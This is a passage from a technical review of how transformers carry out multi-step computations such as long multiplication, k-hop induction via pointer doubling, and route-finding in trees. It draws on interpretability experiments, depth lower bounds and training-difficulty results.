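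For the thousands column, replacing that single vector made the digit follow the carry from the other problem in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Replacing any other position had almost no effect. (After the sixth layer the test would be trivial, because the vector alone determines the output.) This result depended on matching the column sums. In a comparable test on the next column, patching in an average over unmatched problems changed only about 10% of answers.

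Because the sums match, the test can't distinguish a vector that holds the carry alone from one that holds the carry plus the column sum. Bai and colleagues built their probes for the second quantity, $\hat{c}_k$. Satariyan and colleagues therefore have causal evidence, in a different network, for something that the probes could only detect.

The next column to the left, the ten-thousands, comes closer to a tree-like pattern. Replacing the vector at this digit's own space had no effect through the fourth layer. The hundred-thousands digit depends on the same carry, and the network writes it one step earlier. Replacing the vector at that digit's space after the third or fourth layer changed the ten-thousands digit in 36% to 39% of cases. After the fifth layer, replacing the vector at the ten-thousands digit's own space changed the digit in 15% of cases. Most likely, the network assembles the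 carry at the neighbouring position, and a head in a later layer fetches it from there.

This intervention is evidence that the network stores information at one position and retrieves it at another. The percentages are low, though, and most answers did not follow the foreign carry when only one position changed, so the network probably holds the information in more than one place at that stage. Satariyan and colleagues did not identify the heads that retrieve the information, and without them one can't draw the reads into or out of the cache site.

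## Why ordinary training misses the multiplication tree

Bai and colleagues also trained a second copy of their two-layer network on the same multiplication problems as the ICoT network, but showed it only the questions and answers, without the intermediate steps. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but only about 1% of whole products. Both figures levelled off after 13 epochs, and training for 60 didn't improve them.

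Nearly every answer contains a mistake, although the average answer has only one or two wrong digits. If each of the eight digits were right 81% of the time, independently of the others, about 19% of the products would be completely right (0.81⁸). The network has learned some digits and keeps getting others wrong.

### Learning from both ends

Bai and colleagues tracked the training loss (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce) separately for each answer digit. The losses for $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ fell to nearly zero almost at once, and the loss for $c_2$ followed later. The network never learned $c_3$ to $c_6$.

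The units digit $c_0$ depends on one product and $c_1$ on three, so it makes sense that the model learns them first. The leading digit $c_7$ can depend on all sixteen products, but a rough estimate is usually enough. For 8331 × 5015, rounding to 8000 × 5000 gives 40 million, and the first digit is 4. The estimate fails only when the product is near a value where the leading digit changes. For example, 8331 × 4801 also rounds to 40 million, but the exact product is 39,997,131. A rough estimate doesn't help with the middle digits, and calculating them exactly requires many products.

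Other networks learn in a similar order. The networks that Satariyan and colleagues trained began with the first and last digits of the answer and learned the two middle digits last. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a study of how transformers learn arithmetic, reports that networks multiplying a 50-digit number by a single digit learned the answer's digits from both ends at once.

A test by Qiu and colleagues links the difficulty to the overlap between products. When their one-layer network multiplied two five-digit numbers, it got the units digit right every time and the leading digit right 91% of the time. Its accuracy on the six middle digits was between 9.5% and 13.4%, about the same as guessing. They then used multipliers with three zeros in the middle, such as 30007. Long multiplication by such a number has only two nonzero rows, which overlap in two columns. The network's accuracy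 was 29% and 40% in those columns and at least 85% in all the others.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, describe the same difficulty in terms of sensitivity. An output bit's sensitivity is the number of input bits that would each change it if flipped alone. When binary numbers are multiplied, the middle bits of the product are the most sensitive. Earlier work they cite found that transformers can represent highly sensitive functions only with very finely tuned weights, which training rarely finds on long inputs.

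### Stuck without the long-range reads

Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss fastest. Once the network had learned the easy digits, nearly all of the gradient came from the middle digits, but the loss on those digits stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss even though a much better solution exists elsewhere.

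They also have evidence that a network in this state misses some of the dependencies it needs. When they swapped input digits, its scores for the middle answer digits did not respond to some of the earlier digits that should affect them, whereas the ICoT network's scores did. The larger probe errors for the running value $\hat{c}_k$ also suggest this.

A tree may be hard to find by small steps because its parts are of little use separately. Storing a product at some position doesn't reduce the loss until a head in the second layer reads it, and that head has nothing useful to read until the product is there. Computing $c_3$ requires combining ten such products.

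A flat loss curve could mean either that training has reached a local optimum or that it is on a long plateau that more data or time would overcome. A larger network, with 12 layers and 8 heads, did no better, getting about 1% of products and 80% of digits correct. This shows that a moderately larger network fails under Bai and colleagues' training setup, but size may still help. They also cite a two-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned by Yang and colleagues, that levelled off at 95% accuracy.

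### An extra target for two attention heads

If the network fails because it never assembles the running value, training it to do so should help. Bai and colleagues attached a small linear readout to each of two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict $\hat{c}_k$ at the position where the network predicts $c_k$. With $\mathrm{ATT}^2_h$ for the output of head $h$ at that position and $w_h$ for a learned vector, the prediction and the auxiliary loss are

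$$z_k^h = w_h^\top \mathrm{ATT}^2_h, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2 .$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss and $\lambda$ weights the extra target. In the hundreds column of 8331 × 5015, the target is 19. If the two heads predict 17 and 20, their squared errors are 4 and 1.

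With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without any working in its training examples. It again learned $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ first, but then continued inwards through $c_2$, $c_3$, $c_4$ and $c_6$, and learned $c_5$ last.

It may seem surprising that an attention head can produce the running value, since computing a carry involves rounding down. But the carry into column $k$ is $(\hat{c}_{k-1} - c_{k-1})/10$, and substituting this repeatedly gives

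$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j\le k} 10^{\,i+j-k}\, a_i b_j \;-\; \sum_{m<k} 10^{\,m-k}\, c_m .$$

For the hundreds column, that is 18 + 1.6 + 0.05 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 19. The running value is thus a weighted sum of products and answer digits already written, which attention heads can compute. But a weighted sum of raw digits cannot multiply them, so the products must exist before the second layer reads them. Bai and colleagues placed the target on the heads' output, before the second feed-forward network, which strongly encouraged the network to form its products in the first layer.

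Unsurprisingly, then, this network also has a tree in its attention maps. Only one second-layer head attends to all the necessary digits at once, and even that head may be reading stored results, because the positions of the second number's digits can hold products after the first layer.

The experiment shows that a two-layer network can learn the task without ICoT. It also supports the diagnosis that a network trained the ordinary way fails to assemble the running value. However, a target of 19 gives the network more information than the digit 9 and might help for that reason alone. A control, such as an equally detailed extra target that needs no long-range reads, would make the evidence stronger.

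The experiment does not show that the ICoT network uses its tree. The auxiliary loss specifies a quantity but not how the network should compute it, and it produced a different network with at least one attention pattern that differs from the ICoT network's.

### Other ways to learn multiplication

Qiu and colleagues got a transformer to multiply five-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. They added layers, reversed the digits of the answers, and used a larger share of easy examples, in which all but one of the multiplier's digits are fixed at zero.

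| Changes | Products fully correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers, reversed answers | 8.7% |
| More layers, more easy examples | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

Reversing the answers or adding easy examples without extra layers left accuracy at zero. The easy examples probably help because the network can learn single-digit products and carries before it has to add up several rows. Too many easy examples hurt accuracy because the network gets too little practice on hard problems. With reversed answers, accuracy rose from 0% with one layer to 33.6% with two and 97.4% with four.

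Qiu and colleagues later reported 99.9% for deeper networks with reversed answers, which seems inconsistent with the 8.7% in the table. Training on easy examples may explain the difference. The later paper doesn't mention such examples, but its 79.1% for depth alone exactly matches the earlier paper's figure for twelve layers with answers in normal order, so both sets of figures may come from training that included them.

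The format of the problems can matter as much as the choice of examples. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) describes padding every number with zeros to a fixed length, so that each digit always appears in the same place, and reversing the product. With both changes, a transformer accurately multiplied numbers of up to 15 digits directly, whereas without padding it had trouble with four-digit numbers. Results were poor when the maximum length was 20 digits. Bai and colleagues' network also had fixed positions and reversed digits, but it still failed.

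Satariyan and colleagues made an even smaller change, adding spaces between the digits. Their six-layer network got 1% of four-digit products right without the spaces and 78% in the worst of three runs with them. The researchers suggest that spaces help because those positions aren't used for anything else. In an attention tree, the spaces may serve as register tokens. But they also give the network more positions to compute in, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The version without spaces was also run only once.

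Writing out the steps makes the task easier but doesn't guarantee success either. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on the separate steps of long multiplication until it had mastered nearly all of them. The model had seen only 1,800 complete examples when it was tested on writing out whole calculations, multiplying numbers of four to six digits by a single digit. Its accuracy was 42.1%, compared with 13.5% without the preliminary training.

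### Is the long range in the task or in the layout?

The large effect of a few spaces suggests that the difficulty may lie in how people present multiplication to networks. Wei (2026) argues that it does in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. Attention gives transformers direct access to distant tokens, so it would be odd if distance caused their failure. A child doing long multiplication works with two digits and a carry at a time. On Wei's account, the long distances arise only when someone writes both numbers in a line and asks a network with a fixed number of layers for the answer.

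Wei calls a difficulty a mirage if another combination of layout and architecture removes it and also allows a simpler rule that generalises better. As an alternative, Wei proposes a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell repeatedly applies the same rule to update its value based on its neighbours' values. To multiply two binary numbers, the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ starts with the product of their digits, $a_i b_j$. At each step, values outside column 0 move one row down and one column to the left. Each cell in column 0 keeps its remainder after division by two and passes the carry to the cell below.

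For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four products are 1:

| Row stands for | Column 0 at start | Column 1 at start | Column 0 after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The final column has a 1 in the rows for 1 and 8, so the answer is 9.

Wei trained a 321-parameter network to predict single steps of this process on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, then applied it repeatedly to longer numbers. It made no errors at any length tested, up to 4,096 bits (more than 1,200 decimal digits), which is 683 times the longest training length. By contrast, transformers trained on multiplication usually fail on numbers even slightly longer than those in their training data. Five other designs, three of them transformers, started from the same grid but failed on longer numbers.

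The result is impressive, but the grid already contains the products of the bits before the automaton starts. To fill the cell for $a_0 b_{4095}$, ordinary code fetches two bits that are thousands of places apart and multiplies them. In the ICoT network, the proposed role of the tree's lower branches is to fetch distant digits so that they can be multiplied. The grid also lines up the products so that each one slides into the right row. The automaton only has to move them, add them and carry.

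The automaton covers the remaining distance in small steps, about one per bit and 4,106 for the longest numbers. Wei anticipates the objection that this is still long-range dependency, and replies that travelling step by step doesn't count, just as sunlight that takes eight minutes to reach the Earth is not action at a distance. That is a reasonable definition, but a transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers and can't take thousands of small steps. Wei accepts that the dependency is real for such a network. Bai and colleagues' explanation of why their network failed therefore largely stands.

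Amiri and colleagues prove a related limit for an idealised transformer in which each head attends to exactly one position. If the number of layers and heads stays fixed, the number of written steps needed to compute the middle bit of a product grows at least in proportion to the length of the numbers. The limit holds for any position encoding, the signal that tells a network where each token is. The theorem doesn't apply to an input that already contains the products, as Wei's grid does, and it doesn't rule out a direct solution for four-digit numbers.

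The comparison with the five other designs is also weaker than it seems. Wei reports that all of them learned to predict single steps perfectly and failed only when repeating them. But one of the five sees each cell in isolation, and one of the transformers has no information about position. Both designs must therefore treat the two top-row cells in the example above alike, and cannot predict both correctly, because the cells both start at 1 but hold 1 and 0 after one step. Most training states had probably already settled and did not change in the next step, which would make a high score easy to get.

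Wei is right that layout matters, and changing it can help without doing the multiplication in advance. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) combines written intermediate steps with position labels that link digits in the same column. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, goes further by having a small vision-language model do long multiplication while seeing only three cells of a worksheet at a time. Ordinary code lays out the numbers and moves the view, but the model itself computes the single-digit products and carries. Because only 2,446 views can occur, Mohsenvand could check them all and prove that the system is exact at any length. As with Wei's automaton, the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers, and 74,829 × 6,153 takes 56 steps.

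### Large models then and now

Large language models used to be bad at multiplication. In Qiu and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4 got 6 of 100 four-digit products right and none of 100 five-digit ones. The best models have since overcome this. In Mohsenvand's comparison from October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made no errors on products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. But they could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, enough to write out intermediate steps, so the result doesn't show that they can multiply such numbers internally.

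Small models still struggle to multiply when they have to answer immediately. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five open models on nearly 17,000 multiplication problems, from single digits up to three digits times four, and allowed only ten tokens for the answer. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so it usually had the right magnitude. In the two highest columns, most of its wrong digits were off by one. In the tens column, 93% of its wrong digits were correctly odd or even, compared with about 44% expected by chance.

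## Following a chain of references: one hop per layer or a doubling distance

Following a chain of references is harder for a network than multiplying two numbers, because each read supplies the address of the next. In multiplication, the digits the network needs are always in the same places. In the program "K = apple, B = K, D = B", the line for D points to B, and only the line for B shows that the value is stored under K. A network can follow one reference per layer, so a chain of 16 takes at least 16 layers. It can also join references to each other, which doubles the distance covered with each layer, so six layers are enough for the same chain. Researchers have found both strategies in trained networks.

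### Hops in a string of letters

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, turned the induction head into a task with an adjustable number of steps, which they call k-hop induction. A hop starts at a token, goes back to the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token, and lands on whatever came right after it. If $X_i$ is the token at position $i$, then

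$$\mathrm{find}^1(i) = \max\{\,j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i\,\}, \qquad \mathrm{find}^k(i) = \mathrm{find}^1\big(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i)\big),$$

and the answer to the k-hop task is the token at $\mathrm{find}^k(i)$. Their example is the string baebcabebdea:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |

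The last token is an "a". The most recent earlier "a" is at position 6, and a "b" follows it at position 7, so the one-hop answer is "b". The second hop starts from that "b". Only tokens to its left count, which rules out the "b" at position 9. The most recent earlier "b" is at position 4, and a "c" follows it at position 5, so the two-hop answer is "c". A third hop is impossible because no "c" occurs before position 5, so the correct output is a blank.

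### Eight hops in five layers

Pointer doubling works because all positions, not just the last, follow their own references at the same time. Let $p_0$ be the last position, $p_1$ the position one hop from it, and so on up to $p_8$.

| Layer | $p_0$ reads from | What it gets there | Reference now stored at every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the preceding token | that token's identity | none yet |
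| 2 | $p_1$ | the address of $p_1$ | 1 hop |
| 3 | $p_1$ | the address of $p_2$ | 2 hops |
| 4 | $p_2$ | the address of $p_4$ | 4 hops |
| 5 | $p_4$ | the address of $p_8$, and its token | 8 hops |

The first two layers form an ordinary induction head. In each later layer, a position attends to the position its stored reference points to and copies the reference stored there. In layer 5, $p_0$ attends to $p_4$ and copies the four-hop reference already computed at $p_4$. That reference was available because $p_4$ had attended to $p_6$ in layer 4, and $p_6$ had attended to $p_7$ in layer 3. The eight-hop reference is a binary tree made of two four-hop references, each made of two two-hop references, and the positions along the chain are its cache sites. At one hop per layer, the same task would take nine layers, including the first.

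If the number of hops isn't a power of two, each position also stores a second reference for the remaining hops. For eleven hops, it would store a three-hop reference and combine it with the eight-hop one at the end.

### How many layers the task requires

Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with a causal mask can solve the k-hop task with

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. It needs only one head per layer, and its vectors don't get longer as the input grows. The alphabet may have at most as many symbols as the sequence has tokens, and each number in the network needs a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length.

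The formula rounds the logarithm down, which seems to give slightly too few layers. It gives three layers for three hops, but three layers reach only two hops, because every position stores a one-hop reference after layer 2 and a single read in layer 3 joins two of these. The error appears to be in the step of the proof that handles remainders. Rounding up fixes it and adds at most one layer.

The matching lower bound is conditional and applies when $k$ is even and grows in proportion to a power of the sequence length $N$, up to its square root. If the vector length times the number of heads grows no faster than $k^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some positive $\varepsilon$, the depth must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$. Together, the two results determine how depth grows with $k$ for transformers of this limited size. They don't show that any particular number of layers, such as five for eight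 hops, is the minimum.

The bound rests on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which concerns many machines that each hold a small part of a graph and exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that they need a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$ to tell whether the graph is one ring of $N$ points or two rings of $N/2$. Sanford and colleagues show that such machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth. They also show how to write such a graph with $k$ points as a string in which two hops make one step along a ring. So $k$ hops make $k/2$ steps, which lead back to the start only if there are two rings. A very shallow transformer for k-hop induction would therefore let the machines tell the two cases apart in fewer rounds than the conjecture allows.

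The size limit matters because a wide enough network could copy the whole input to one position and solve the task there with its feed-forward part. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves a limit for a single attention layer without a feed-forward network, and the proof doesn't rely on a conjecture. Such a layer with $k$ heads can't solve the task for $k+1$ hops, however long the vectors and however precise the numbers.

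Writing out intermediate steps is an inefficient substitute for depth. According to Sanford and colleagues, a one-layer transformer must write at least $k$ intermediate tokens, unless it is very large.

### Networks trained on up to sixteen hops

To find out whether training produces such networks, Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens over an alphabet of four. Each problem began with a random number $k$ from 0 to 16, and the network had to give the k-hop answer at every position. The networks in the main series had four heads per layer, vectors of length 128, and 0.4 to 1.2 million parameters.

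| Layers | Longest chain learned with small error | Longest chain the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 6 | 16 (the longest tested) | 31 |

Each extra layer doubled the number of hops the transformer could follow. With three layers, the error stayed below 1% for one and two hops and then rose quickly. Sanford and colleagues think the results agree with their formula, but the formula fits better if the logarithm is rounded up.

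Doubling the number of heads and the vector length helped about as much as adding one layer but required many more parameters. The vectors were longer than the input, so a network could have stored much of the string at one position. This may be why the shallower networks did better than chance on chains too long for them to follow by doubling.

The attention maps also resemble the design. For sixteen hops, pointer doubling reads from positions 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops away in layers 2 to 6. In the six-layer network, the heads that Sanford and colleagues plotted for one input read from the preceding token in layer 1 and from positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away in layers 2 to 6. The mismatch in layer 5 matters because no position stores a reference longer than four hops before that layer. Reading from three hops away therefore reaches at most seven hops, and another head must supply the eighth.

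They then compared every head with every hop distance on ten inputs. Heads in successful networks closely matched particular distances, but a four-layer network that failed at sixteen hops had no clear matches after layer 2. This evidence is correlational because they did not remove any heads or patch any stored references. A direct test of the mechanism could copy the reference at $p_4$ from another string and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

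A blog post, *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer*, adds a cruder causal test. Its networks tracked variables through 150 renamings, and the number of hops they could follow also grew by much more than one per layer. In the five-layer network, the author replaced the values of one head at a time with that head's values from another prompt. Accuracy on a prompt that the network had solved perfectly fell to between 20% and 88%, depending on the head. This shows that the heads matter, but not how long a reference each one carries.

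These networks can also learn to follow one hop per layer instead of doubling the distance. When Sanford and colleagues trained the six-layer network on just 1,000 examples, it did well on three hops but poorly on long chains. Its attention maps show layers 4, 5 and 6 each following one hop.

### What else a little depth makes possible

Following a chain is one of several tasks for which depth only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves this for regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. A network with $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers is enough for strings of length $n$, because it can combine neighbouring blocks. The paper also proves it for deciding whether a path connects two points of a graph. Each round uses two layers and doubles the length of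 the paths considered. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers can handle either task at every length.

By their count, 32 layers are enough for graphs with 128 points and 80 layers for graphs with 2.1 billion. However, the construction uses $n^3$ padding tokens (register tokens) as working memory for a graph with $n$ points, so a graph with 128 points already needs about two million.

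Width and written steps are poor substitutes for depth. If the number of layers is fixed, the width has to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length, and a logarithmic number of written steps isn't enough either. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on a hard regular language and found that the models needed about 4.8 more layers each time the input length doubled.

Other questions are shaped like a tree. For example, finding the US state whose highest mountain is the lowest requires finding the highest mountain in each state and then comparing them. In *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025) model such questions as trees in which every node picks one of its children's answers. They prove that a transformer with $L$ layers can handle any tree of depth up to $L$. Each layer solves all the sub-questions at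 one level, starting from the bottom. The number of layers is therefore set by the tree's depth, which is about $\log_2 n$ for a balanced binary tree of $n$ nodes but can approach $n$ for a long chain.

The lower bound shows, again under a standard conjecture, that no constant number of layers is enough for all trees, but it doesn't show that every level needs its own layer. The network also receives the tree's structure in its position encodings, so it doesn't have to work out which facts belong together.

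### A network that exists may be hard to find

All of these theorems show only that suitable weights exist. Training has to reach those weights through small improvements, and it can get stuck on the way, as it did with the multiplication networks. For chains, there is a proof of how badly training can get stuck.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that alternates between $k$ lookup tables in the prompt and $k$ hidden tables that the network must learn. In one example, the prompt gives John's position, quarterback, and the day of the football game. To work out when John plays, the network must have learned in training that quarterbacks play football. Pointer doubling solves the task in $\log_2 k + 1$ layers when $k$ is a power of two. But a learner that sees only full-length problems needs a number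 of examples or computing steps that grows exponentially with $k$. The proof covers methods that learn from averages over the data, a common model of gradient descent.

The hidden tables are hard to learn because finding only some of them barely improves the final answers. A learner that has found all but one and guesses the last at random answers about as badly as one that knows none, so the gradient gives almost no indication of how to improve.

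Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns the task from a polynomial number of examples if the training data also include shorter problems, with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $k$ steps. The problems can be presented in order of difficulty or mixed together. Sanford and colleagues trained on such a mixture, drawing a separate $k$ between 0 and 16 for each problem.

### Muşat's stacked heads

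*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) shows the need for easier problems even more clearly, and goes further in testing the mechanism. The task interleaves four chains. In each chain, pairs such as C–D, B–C and A–B are followed later by the query A, and the network has to find the end of the chain, D. Every symbol is a new random vector of four numbers in each problem, so the network cannot rely on memorised symbols.

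Muşat trained 64 networks with one to eight layers to output only the end of a three-step chain, and all of them failed. Another 64 networks had to output every symbol along a five-step chain, which Muşat calls an implicit curriculum. These networks always learned the symbols in order, and the later symbols required more layers. An induction head is enough to output the first symbol, so it is useful as soon as it forms. The next head can then start from what the induction head retrieves.

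To see the mechanism, Muşat trained three networks with twelve layers and one head per layer on three-step chains, using the implicit curriculum. Only four of the twelve heads in each network carried the information. The first linked the two symbols of each pair, as in an induction head, and the other three were arranged differently in each network. Three heads would have been enough, so none of the networks learned the shortest solution.

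Muşat worked out these circuits in steps:

1. Plot each head's attention map on several inputs and list patterns that could explain it.
2. Replace the map with each candidate pattern. For a useful head, this means a weight of one on the expected position and zero elsewhere. For an idle head, it means uniform attention or attention only to itself.
3. Keep the simplest pattern for which the loss stays below 0.05.
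4. Replace all the maps at once and check the loss again.
5. Remove each remaining path separately, to make sure that the circuit contains nothing superfluous.

The loss is the mean squared error on vectors whose entries have variance one, so a network that always outputs zeros would score about 1. The intact networks scored below 0.01. With every map replaced, all three networks still scored below 0.05, and removing a further path raised the loss to between 0.17 and 0.89. This is strong causal evidence for where the heads read, because the networks still worked when they could read from nowhere else. It is weaker evidence for what the heads copy, because the replacement doesn't change that.

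Removing the first useful head in each network raised the loss only to between 0.05 and 0.1, but this apparent exception is a result of the method. The head prepares the keys that later heads use to find their targets, and those keys no longer matter once the researcher has set the targets by hand.

A fourth network had 24 layers and was trained on four-step chains. After about 450 passes through the data, heads in layers 14 and 21 suddenly formed an induction head that retrieved the first symbol. Heads in layers 22, 23 and 24 soon followed, retrieving the second, third and fourth symbols at one hop per layer. Muşat proves that the task takes at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers for $D$ steps, on the simplifying assumption that a position can read only from positions with which it already shares some information. For four steps, this minimum is two layers, well below the network's 24.

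The difference in depth probably explains much of the contrast between Muşat's results and those of Sanford and colleagues, whose six-layer networks could reach sixteen hops only by doubling. The training targets may matter too. Sanford's networks had to answer at every position, which made references stored in the middle of a chain useful in their own right, whereas Muşat scored only the answers to the queries.

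### Do language models double?

The best evidence suggests that models follow chains of memorised facts one hop at a time. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained networks with the smallest GPT-2 architecture on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that combine two, three or four of them. Probes detected the intermediate people one after another in successively deeper layers, and the researchers used activation patching to check whether the answer depended on them. They also argue theoretically that depth must grow in proportion to the number of hops. Doubling needs a position for every link so that the network can process all the links in parallel, but memorised facts have no positions in the prompt.

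The required data grew much faster than the depth. With 500 people and 20 relations, about 20,000 questions were enough for two hops, but three hops took 200,000 and four hops two million. Allowing only one possibility for each of the first two relations cut the four-hop requirement to 20,000, so the need for more data comes mainly from the number of possible combinations. Starting with shorter questions also reduced the data needed.

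When the references are in the prompt, language models could double the distance they follow with each layer. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) tested this in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, using short programs like the one about K, B and D, with several chains mixed together. Thirteen open base models, with up to 32 billion parameters, reliably followed only 1.4 to 3.6 lines when they had to answer immediately. OLMo-3 managed about 2.6 lines with either 32 or 64 layers, so the extra layers didn't help. Muşat had found that large language models were nearly perfect on chains of up to five equations, which suggests that the limit also depends on the model and the prompt.

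Jin and colleagues then added a small trainable correction, known as a LoRA, at a single layer of Qwen3-8B without changing the model's own weights. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%. Because the correction acts on each token separately, only the model's existing attention heads can move information between positions.

Jin and colleagues used linear probes to measure how far down a 16-line program one could read off which chain each line belonged to.

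| After layer | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last readable line | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Lines up the chain that attention reaches | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

One hop per layer, starting from line 5, would have reached line 11 by layer 22, and strict doubling would have passed line 16 by layer 18. The model does something in between, which Jin and colleagues call a relay. It reads from further back as it resolves more lines, but its reads spread over several earlier lines instead of jumping to one exact address.

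Causal tests support this account. When Jin and colleagues blocked each line's attention to the line it refers to in layers 14 to 22, accuracy on chains of six, eight and twelve lines fell to chance. Blocking it in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98% or higher. Removing the eight heads with the longest reads lowered accuracy on 16-line programs to 65%, while removing eight random heads from the same layers left it at 90%. The long reads therefore contribute to the answer, though the tests don't determine the exact algorithm.

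The correction extended the model's reach to 20.5 lines when applied at layer 20, but only to 5.2 at layer 21, because too few of the middle layers that run the relay were left. Jin and colleagues also trained corrections for earlier versions of OLMo, saved during its original training. The corrected model followed 10.2 lines after 84 billion tokens of training and 23.7 after 336 billion, while the uncorrected model stayed below two lines throughout. Ordinary training on text had therefore been building the ability to follow long chains, although the model's direct answers didn't show it.

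## Finding a route through a tree: climbing from the goal and storing partial paths

Unlike a chain of references, which a network only has to follow, a tree forks, and the right branch to take near the top depends on where the branches lead several levels down. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find routes through trees, worked out how it does so, and tested much of their explanation by changing values inside the network.

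Each problem is a random tree of 16 numbered nodes, each with at most two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges in random order, each as a parent followed by its child, and then gives the goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf (a node without children). The network has to write the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. More than $10^{17}$ such trees exist, so memorization can't explain the score.

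Here is one possible problem, with letters instead of numbers:

```
A ─┬─ B ── C ── D ── E ── F ── G ── H
   └─ I ── J ─┬─ K ─┬─ M
              │     └─ N ─┬─ O
              │           └─ P
              └─ L
```

If the goal is M, the correct output is I, J, K, M. At A the network has to choose between B and I, and neither edge includes M. Searching downwards might mean exploring most of the tree. Climbing from M involves no choice, because every node except the root has exactly one parent. M's parent is K, K's is J, J's is I and I's is A, so the first move must be I. For this reason, Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, say that trees largely remove the need for real search. But the network still has to complete the climb internally before it can write its first move.

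### One level per layer

The first layer's attention head copies each parent into the residual stream at the next token, its child, so the position of M in "K → M" records the whole edge. The head also copies the goal to every later position, including the last, where the network predicts its next move. Where the head attends depends only on position. This works because every tree has 15 edges, which puts the goal in the same place in every prompt.

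From the second layer on, heads that Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads climb the tree. A deduction head starts from a node, finds the edge leading into it, and copies that edge's parent. This is the reverse of an induction head, which finds an earlier token and copies what came after it. The vocabulary has separate tokens for a node as a parent and as a child, which makes it easier to tell the edge into a node from the edges out of it.

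| Layer | What the last position reads | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal | M |
| 2 | the edge K → M, stored at M | K |
| 3 | the edge J → K, stored at K | J |
| 4 | the edge I → J, stored at J | I |
| 5 | the edge A → I, stored at I | A |

After layer 5, the last position has the complete route, and the node just below A is the next move. In general, the head in layer $\ell$ adds the node $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal, so a network with $L$ layers can climb $L - 1$ edges, which is five for this six-layer network. When the root is only four edges above the goal, as it is here, the head in layer 6 doesn't act as a deduction head. Once the network has written I, it climbs from M again to find the next move, and repeats this until it reaches the goal.

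The tree in the prompt is part of the problem, while the attention tree describes the network's computation. In the prompt's tree, the nodes are labels, and an edge means that one label is the parent of another. In the attention tree, the nodes are token positions at particular layers. For the goal M, the attention tree has a trunk at the last position, which runs up through the layers, and a short side branch for each edge of the route, because layer 1 had to join parent and child before a later layer could read the pair. The long branch from B to H isn't in this attention tree. If the goal were H, the prompt would contain the same edges, but the network would read a different set of them. The prompt's tree can have up to 15 levels of edges, but the attention tree can't have more levels than the network has layers.

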